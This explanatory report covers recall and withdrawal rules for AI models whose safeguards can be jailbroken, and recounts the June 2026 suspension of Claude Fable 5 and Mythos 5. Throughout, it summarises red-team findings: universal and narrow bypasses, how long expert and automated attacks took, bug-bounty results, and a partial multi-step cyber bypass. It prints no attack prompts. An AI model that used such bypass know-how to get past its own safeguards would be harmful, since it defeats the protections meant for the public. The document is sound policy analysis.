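# Withdrawal and recall rules for deployed AI models whose safeguards can be bypassed

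## Recalls, safeguards and bypasses

Companies release their most capable AI models with safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help, for example with a cyberattack. A withdrawal rule determines when the failure of those safeguards should take a model off the market. Recall law for goods such as food, drugs and medical devices mostly deals with a simpler kind of failure, in which someone finds a defect and the maker repairs the product or takes it back. An AI safeguard, by contrast, usually stops most people but not someone who tries hard enough, and when the developer fixes one weakness, the next tester finds another.

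Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes the same view in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). He explains that a model learns where to refuse from examples, and no set of examples marks that boundary perfectly. A rule that required withdrawal after any bypass would therefore eventually remove every model. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, when a US government order led it to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* claimed that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this claim, but Hayum also supports the premise that full robustness is probably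 impossible.

### Recall, withdrawal, suspension and patch

Lawmakers do not use "recall" and "withdrawal" consistently, but the European Union's AI Act distinguishes them. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a recall as a measure to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers (the people and organisations that use it) have it. A withdrawal is a measure to stop a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. The Act applies both terms to AI systems and separately defines the general-purpose models on which many systems run.

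The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates recalls from withdrawals in a different way. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Title 21* define a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a product that violates the law and against which the agency would take legal action. A correction can be a repair or a new label, and the firm can make it without moving the product. A "market withdrawal" is a removal or correction where the violation is minor or there is none. By analogy, a fix that a developer installs in a running AI model could count as a recall in American usage. The FDA also sorts recalls into three classes by how likely and how serious the harm from using the product is, so a defect alone does not determine a recall's urgency.

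For AI models, it helps to define these terms by what happens to access. Withdrawal means that a developer or government ends or suspends access to a deployed model. A suspension is a withdrawal after which access may be restored. A patch changes the model or its safeguards to close a known bypass while people keep using the model. Recall, in the sense of retrieving or disabling units already in users' hands, depends on where the model is physically stored.

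A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, so users never hold the model. Withdrawal means that the servers stop answering requests, and a recall amounts to the same act because users have nothing to return. The weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, can stay in the data centre, so the developer can restore access. A patch also reaches everyone at once. After the June suspension, Anthropic added a filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

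An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can copy, alter and run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, states that nobody can recall weights after release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install an update. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks cross borders and no government can reverse a release.

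| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The developer changes the safeguards on its servers, and every user gets the change | The developer publishes a new version, and old copies keep working |
| Suspension | The servers stop answering for a time | Download pages close for a time, and existing copies keep running |
| Permanent withdrawal | Access ends for good, and the developer may delete the weights | The developer and hosting sites stop offering the model, and copies remain |
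| Recall | The same act as withdrawal | No method reaches all the copies |

The boundary between hosted and open-weight models is less firm than it looks in the table. If cloud partners hold a hosted model's weights, the developer needs their cooperation to withdraw it. If thieves copied the weights, the model would pose the risks of an open-weight one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

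### The layers of safeguards

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing body for AI, describes misuse safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. Developers use several at once, an approach they call defence in depth. Each layer has weaknesses, and developers hope that the next layer will stop an attacker who gets through one. In September 2026, OpenAI described such a system for its model GPT-6 Astra: trained refusals, then classifiers, then detection after the fact.

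Refusal training comes first because it shapes the model itself. Developers show the model examples of good answers, ask people to rate its outputs, and adjust the weights to favour what the raters preferred, which includes declining dangerous requests. They also train the model to handle prompts that previously got through, but this works only for weaknesses that somebody has already found. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers should respond to incidents, points out that such training steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model learns less of it, but customers often want the same knowledge. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them as well as help intruders exploit them.

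The next layer consists of classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. A classifier can block harmless requests or miss harmful ones, and the developer chooses which error to tolerate. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work, such as developing exploits, which professionals also do legitimately. It allows much low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools already find, and intends to allow benign work, such as debugging. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones, and calls these requests the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

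Monitoring works more slowly. The developer keeps records of use, looks for patterns of abuse across conversations, and closes the accounts responsible. Anthropic required 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data so that it could investigate bypasses, and acknowledged that it lost goodwill because of the policy. Monitoring cannot take back an answer that an attacker already has, but it can stop the attacker from getting more, which matters when an attack needs many steps.

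A security professional testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into it may type the same request. The text alone cannot establish who they are or whether they have permission, so developers can reserve some capabilities for users whose identity they have checked. Anthropic, for example, built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model. It gave Fable 5 strong safeguards for general release and offered Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

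Most of this protection is part of the hosted service, not the model weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove any filter supplied with it and undo its refusal training, and the developer cannot see how they use it. Anyone reporting that a hosted model's safeguards failed should specify which layers failed, because a prompt that the classifier missed but monitoring caught within the hour is a different event from one that nobody noticed.

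### Narrow and universal bypasses

A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model that gets an answer its safeguards should have blocked. Some bypasses unlock much more than others. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and forbids it to reveal any murderer. As a safety margin, the publisher also blocks every question about a final chapter. One reader finds a wording that makes the chatbot name the inn where one book's final chapter takes place. The safeguard has failed, but only within the safety margin, and the reader has learned nothing the publisher wanted to hide. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. Another reader gets the chatbot to name the murderer in that one book, which is a narrow bypass because it unlocks one specific behaviour or a few. A reader who finds a single wording that reveals the murderer in every book has a universal bypass, which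 unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour.

Definitions differ on how broad a class of behaviour a bypass must unlock to be "universal". Anthropic applies the term to a method that unblocks a wide range of a model's cyber capabilities. CNAS counts a bypass as universal when the same added text works across many different requests, even in unrelated domains, and its proposed scale separates techniques that cover one domain from those that cover several. A technique that unlocked every kind of cyberattack help but nothing in biology would be universal by Anthropic's usage but below the top of the CNAS scale. A rule that uses the term therefore has to specify the class of behaviour it means.

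### Uplift

How dangerous a bypass is depends on its uplift as well as its breadth. Uplift, or capability gain, is what a bypassed model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. If an online encyclopedia already gives away the plots of all the publisher's novels, even the universal bypass gives readers no new information. But a narrow bypass that reveals the ending of a novel that is still unpublished does more damage than revealing the plots of all the others.

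Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A bypassed model that found the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have provided uplift. The same output today would provide none, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell. A model's uplift therefore depends on the date, and a finding of uplift can become outdated in a few months as other tools improve.

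The argument for measuring danger this way is that withdrawing a model deprives attackers only of help they cannot get elsewhere, while legitimate users lose everything the model offers. If a free scanner or a rival model gives the same help, withdrawal barely hinders attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the same reasoning for the release of open-weight models, using the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds to what existing technology already poses.

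It also sets out the main objection, which is that each new model may add only a little to the one before, so every release passes the test while the total risk climbs. The choice of baseline is also open to dispute, since developers defending a product will tend to prefer a generous one and worried officials a strict one. For example, a rival hosted model may be able to do the same task, but it is doubtful that it counts as an available tool if its own safeguards keep attackers from using it. I think uplift is still better to measure than the alternatives, but only if the rule fixes the baseline and the date in advance.

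### The parts of a withdrawal rule

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to decide how they will respond before an incident happens, including what will trigger the response and who has the authority to act. A government rule needs the same preparation. It needs a trigger, the finding or event that requires or permits withdrawal, which could be any universal bypass, a certain degree of uplift or actual harm. It needs a standard of evidence, so that someone other than the person who reported the bypass can reproduce it and judge what it unlocks. It must also specify who decides, whether the developer, a regulator or a court.

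The rule must also specify the remedy. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of response: restrictions on particular users, on the frequency of use, on the model's features and on its applications, and lastly shutdown. A loose trigger does far more damage when it leads to a shutdown than when it leads to a patch, so the trigger must suit the remedy. Finally, the rule must state what the developer has to fix, and who has to confirm the fix, before access resumes. Otherwise, the decision-maker can make a suspension last as long as they like.

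## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 after researchers got past its safeguards. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the government used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Users lost access on 12 June, three days after the model's release, and regained it on 1 July.

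Anthropic and the government agree on what the order required but disagree about the phone calls that led to it and how dangerous the bypass was. Most of the reporting on those calls relies on anonymous sources on both sides.

### The release and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its trusted partners on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours before the release trying to break Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal bypass. A source close to the company claimed in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

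An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government new models before release. According to several unnamed sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case.

The warning came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of the release. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. It had also begun selling Fable 5 to its cloud customers, advertising the model's "strong safeguards".

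Reporters give two versions of how the finding reached the White House. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. In their account, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call scheduled on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that the cyber capabilities of all the leading developers' models worried him. In *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a report for Politico, Cai and Haslett (2026) cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback.

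Amazon has not made clear whether the government asked for the test. Its spokesperson would say only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks. If the government did ask, it was doing something close to safety monitoring; otherwise, the case began with an investor's remark on a call about another subject. Axios also reported that at least five other unnamed companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

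### The calls of 12 June

On Friday several senior officials, including Bessent, White House cyber director Sean Cairncross and chief of staff Susie Wiles, met to discuss the model. They then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who eventually joined three calls with about half a dozen officials. The times below come from different sides and are not entirely consistent.

| Time on 12 June (US Eastern) | Event | Who gave the time |
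|---|---|---|
| Morning | The issue reaches the top of the White House | Unnamed officials, to Cai and Haslett |
| About noon | Officials first ask for Amodei | A person close to Anthropic, to Cai and Haslett |
| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed Anthropic source, to Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic, in a public statement |
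| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. A person familiar with Anthropic's position replied that there was "never any begging", only a deadline and no details of the threat. Officials also said Anthropic told them Amodei was at a wellness retreat, but the company's spokesperson called this "absolutely false".

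The accounts of the deadline conflict less than they seem to. The 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. expired at 2:30, and the letter arrived almost three hours after that, so there was time for both an ultimatum and a long argument. The main disagreement is over whether officials explained the threat and whether Anthropic refused to address it.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI "czar", made the government's case under his own name the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his post at length. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". His post is the fullest on-the-record account of the refusal, but he presented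 it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, and he did not claim to have been on the calls.

A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), another copy of Politico's story, gives the officials' account, in which Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". An official who wanted the model offline that afternoon could easily have heard a request for time as a refusal, while Amodei thought he was clearing up a misunderstanding. Nobody disputes that Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 before the order arrived.

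In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with officials that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down, even though he regards the evidence against the model as worthless. He argues that a government needs the power to demand this, and that officials who assert an emergency deserve some deference while others check their claims.

Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company declined contract terms that would have allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes. Anthropic was contesting the designation in court. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the June order. Nolan reports that Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served briefly in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme caution about national security. No public evidence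 establishes a link, but the dispute helps explain why neither side assumed the other was acting in good faith.

### The order and the shutdown

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which used export-control law to require a government licence before Anthropic gave any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Trump approved the decision, according to Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

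Reporters who saw the letter differ on whether Lutnick explained the restrictions. Bloomberg reported that the letter gave no basis for them. Reuters, in a story Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick named the harm he feared but not the finding that led him to fear it. Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no specific details and that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a bypass.

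The order allowed Americans to keep using both models but covered non-citizens living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. This is because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

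*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor report, says Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely. That is a correct reading of the order, but the company had little practical alternative. Mowshowitz cites Wall Street Journal reporting as confirmation that officials meant to force a complete takedown. If so, they used a rule about foreigners to get the models withdrawn for everyone.

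Amazon had bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from Anthropic's trusted partners. Mowshowitz saw no reason for that. He quotes a report that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, failed to obtain an exemption for British users.

### What Amazon had found

Outsiders know Amazon's paper mainly through the accounts of Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic sent a copy. According to Anthropic, the bypassed model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, were among those that found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists for the exploit demonstration reproduced it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.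 Anthropic concluded that the bypass reached only into the safety margin and provided no uplift.

The company ran these tests on its own product, and its account changed over time. On 12 June it wrote of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention the exploit code, which appears only in its 30 June post. The omission does not undermine the comparison with weaker models, but it made the finding sound milder when the dispute was most intense.

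Moussouris runs the firm Luta Security and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Turning the model's output into test scripts then took several manual steps. She concludes that the model had helped with ordinary defensive work: finding a flaw, repairing it and checking the repair. In her view, this was not a bypass, and any attempt to stop the behaviour would make the model worse at defence.

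She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her, but she does have a settled view on the wider question, since she spent years negotiating exemptions from international export controls for defensive security work. She was less dismissive to the Washington Examiner than in her essay, telling it that the researchers were trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards to the underlying Mythos model, and that further steps could turn the output into working demonstrations of an attack.

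Officials considered the findings much more serious. One White House official told Cai and Haslett that they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, and felt they had "proof". Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic and Moussouris both contradict that description, and neither the government nor Amazon has published evidence for it. Sacks argued more generally that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious.

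Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides were asking different questions. Anthropic asked whether an attacker could have got the model's output elsewhere, while officials were more concerned with what else the model could do if its safeguards were bypassed. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. On that view, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same flaws does not address the officials' concern, because bypassing Fable 5's safeguards might give an attacker access to Mythos's abilities, which bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards would not.

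Mowshowitz illustrates this argument by comparing Fable 5 to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, where the escape matters more than the flowers. He would accept the argument in many other safety cases but rejects it here because he thinks the safeguards held, and he proposes an experiment to check. Testers would take real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can exploit and the weaker models cannot. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would attack the software using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others tried with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If the first attacker did better, the bypass would have provided uplift.

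Anthropic's published tests show that weaker models could match Fable 5 on the examples Amazon chose, which were easy enough for Haiku 4.5 to manage the exploit. But they do not show how Fable 5 would have performed with the same technique on a task the weaker models could not do. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. Moussouris's reading makes this plausible, but the public has to take it largely on trust.

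The government has an even weaker case. It wanted to remove a product that, by Anthropic's count, reached hundreds of millions of people, but it has published neither the NSA's reasoning nor any test of its own. On the public evidence, Anthropic is probably right about what Amazon demonstrated, but it is unknown how much further the technique could have gone.

### The suspicion of Chinese access

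A second explanation for the order appeared on 13 June. Albergotti reported, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, that the White House had acted partly on suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. A hostile state could use such access to attack American systems or to train a copy of the model on its answers (distillation). Albergotti could not establish which group was involved, how it might have gained access or how the White House had learned of the suspected access.

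Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the bypass and the export controls, and that the company blocks its products inside China. Neither statement rules out such access, since officials may have withheld intelligence from the company and people can get around a geographical block. Tom's Hardware notes that unauthorised users had already reached the restricted Mythos model in April, using information from a data breach.

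Lutnick's reference to Chinese and Russian military intelligence fits the suspicion but does little to confirm it, because the export rules he cited concern such users anyway. Retelling the Semafor story, Nolan writes that the group was suspected of using Amazon's bypass, whereas Albergotti writes only of access to Mythos by unknown means. If the group used stolen credentials for Mythos 5, the problem would be control of accounts, which a new classifier on Fable 5 would not fix. Access to Mythos might explain why the order covered both models, but officials have never publicly given that reason.

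### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend of 13 June. Monday's talks ended with the controls still in place, according to three people briefed on them (WIRED, *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5*). The administration still believed that some of the model's guardrails could be disabled. That objection was hard to resolve because fully robust guardrails are probably not achievable.

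Officials' public statements did not make the standard any clearer. In Fox Business, a senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness". Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that on 19 June Trump said the company had "behaved very responsibly" once it received the order. Members of Congress wrote to demand answers on 18 June, and a news report reproduced by Rep. Liccardo's office noted that the government had still given no official explanation.

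The Commerce Department first eased the suspension on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and dropped the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex to his letter. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes him reserving the right to adjust the requirements again if circumstances changed. Fable 5 remained suspended. Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards, because the government could approve its users by name.

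On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the June controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented". Anthropic restored access the next day. It had so far regained approval for Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations, and was still working with the government to restore the model for its other partners.

The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers which get through may contain information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic has not published the test set behind the 99% figure, which does not measure resistance to other techniques. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic promised to reduce the extra false alarms over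 time.

Moussouris's prediction was half right. She had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the behaviour, according to its own figures, but the fix also made the model refuse more requests from defenders and ordinary programmers.

Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only public source for this verdict. The verdict is somewhat at odds with an order based on the old safeguards' failure, though strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

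Amazon, whose report had started the affair, endorsed the result. Amy Herzog, the security chief of its cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers had helped improve the protections, and judged that Fable 5 now gave adversaries no significant new security capabilities. She also wrote that the most important objective of these guardrails was to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research, which may explain why Amazon took its own finding more seriously than Moussouris did.

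Alongside the classifier, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant bypasses quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will fund joint research with its own staff and computing power.
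- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It also promised to monitor the main channels for bypass reports around the clock and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale.

It is not clear which of these steps the government required. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate. When the controls ended, Fox Business could not determine which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, and neither side answered its questions (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Another developer in Anthropic's position would therefore not know what it had to do to have the controls lifted.

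### The government's account in July

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and had been on some of the calls with Amodei, gave the House Committee on Foreign Affairs the fullest official explanation in mid-July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny Jassy's role. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the committee. He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

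Kessler did not say whether he meant that CAISI had assessed the bypass itself or had earlier assessed how capable the model was. If CAISI assessed the bypass, it had about a day to do so, because Amazon's report reached senior officials on Thursday and Lutnick's letter went out late on Friday afternoon. If he meant the earlier assessment, the government already knew of the danger posed by the model's capabilities before a release to which, according to Anthropic's side, it had not objected. Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter, and said that the law required no such review.

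Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler also presented the restrictions as a step towards objective standards across the government. Members of both parties pressed him on why the rules had not come first. When Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

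## Why a bypass is close to certain, and how long it takes

Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release, and specialist testers have often bypassed other models' safeguards faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal bypass, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system it had tested. With these bypasses, the systems gave answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

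The time these bypasses took varied widely. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, asking both for help with biological misuse. An expert bypassed one system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Bypassing the other's took a new attack and more than seven hours of expert work, about 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Biology is one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, by AISI's Xander Davies (2025), reports that a bypass took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI says such gaps arise because developers may build an extra classifier for one subject only, and because a subject with few harmless uses is easier to guard without blocking legitimate users.

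More capable models are not automatically harder to bypass. When AISI compared models' scores on a standard benchmark with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

### Tests of the strongest safeguards

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports one of the best results for defenders. Its prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. A more practical version still raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, paying outsiders to report weaknesses, and participants found one universal bypass.

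The next generation of classifiers followed in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the new system without finding a universal bypass. CNAS puts the number of attempts at 198,000. The paper also reports that the system refused only 0.05% of requests in real use, so the protection rarely inconvenienced ordinary users.

In that test, an attack succeeded only if it got answers to all eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in as much detail as an undefended model would give. CNAS notes that testers did find narrower bypasses. The test did not cover cyberattacks, so it offers little guidance on a model like Fable 5.

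Finding no universal bypass in 1,700 hours of testing also cannot confidently exclude a rate as high as one per 570 hours of work. If bypasses turned up at that steady average rate, testers would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. One person would need several months of full-time work to put in 570 hours, but 500 people could do it in a little over an hour.

In February 2026, AISI announced in *Updates on AISI's work* an automated attack technique that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. CNAS considers this the start of a period in which bypasses are easier to find.

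Two months later, AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal bypass. The bypass worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

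The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, on an automated search for universal bypasses before releasing the model in July. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the card also records that AISI found universal cyber bypasses in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. If Penligent's summary is accurate, even a very large internal search left weaknesses that a few outside experts could find quickly.

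### What testers found in Fable 5

Anthropic and CNAS give different impressions of how well Fable 5's safeguards held up in testing. On 12 June Anthropic stated that no tester had yet found a universal bypass. CNAS wrote that AISI had developed a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. CNAS cited Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which Anthropic published with the model to describe its tests. The card supports both statements, but AISI's success was less complete than CNAS's summary suggests.

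AISI reported that its testers found a bypass within a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks, such as how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days of work, they sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack using software tools. They could not reliably get it to complete long tasks, and they were still modifying the bypass when Anthropic released the model. CNAS doesn't mention that the multi-step attacks worked only sometimes or that the model did not reliably complete long tasks.

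Anthropic's claim was right by its own demanding definition. In the card, a universal bypass is one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and AISI had not achieved that. A bypass that gets the model to answer single questions across several kinds of cyberattack might well count under the looser definition in AISI's own *Trends Report*, although AISI did not call it universal. Anthropic's June statement left out how far AISI had got in under three days.

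AISI called its results interim and warned that the hours did not measure Fable 5's relative robustness, so they don't show whether it was easier or harder to bypass than GPT-5.5. AISI had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

Anthropic reports several other tests in the card. In some, testers attacked its older model Opus 4.8 running with nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5.

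| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal bypass, two that worked on a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days adapting one method, about five more on AISI's automated technique | A working attack on a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks, no universal bypass |
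| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No bypass |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Uneven blocking of borderline requests, no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 publicly known bypasses | No help with harmful single requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 exchanges per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

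The bug bounties were a weaker test of the safeguards than real attacks would be. Participants could not automate their attacks at scale or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back, which makes its result more informative. It completed 73% of the same tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with those models' standard safeguards, so 5% is a large improvement. Anthropic adds that some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

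The unnamed partner tried publicly available bypasses, and none worked, while AISI's experts developed their own and got answers within hours. Fable 5's safeguards seem to have been very good at stopping known attacks but less good against a skilled team with a new one. Trajectory Labs did not find a universal bypass with AISI's automated technique, which suggests that the technique does not defeat every strong safeguard within days, at least when others use it.

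Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not expect the classifiers to be perfect, but did expect them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. On 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal bypass of Fable 5. In September, it reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" bypass of the successor, Fable 5.1. This is different from knowing of no universal bypass, because severity depends on more than how broadly a bypass works.

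Outsiders also disagree with Anthropic about what counts as a bypass, so any count of bypasses depends on whose definition is used. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed a bypass shortly after the launch and that Anthropic said it was not a real one.

### Why perfect safeguards are unlikely

A safeguard has to block dangerous requests while answering the others, because one that refused every request would be perfectly robust but would make the model unusable. People can word a request in far more ways than a classifier's training examples can cover, so the classifier has to extrapolate to unfamiliar wordings, and it sometimes classifies a dangerous request as safe. Better data can reduce these errors, as CNAS's Hayum accepts, but can't eliminate them.

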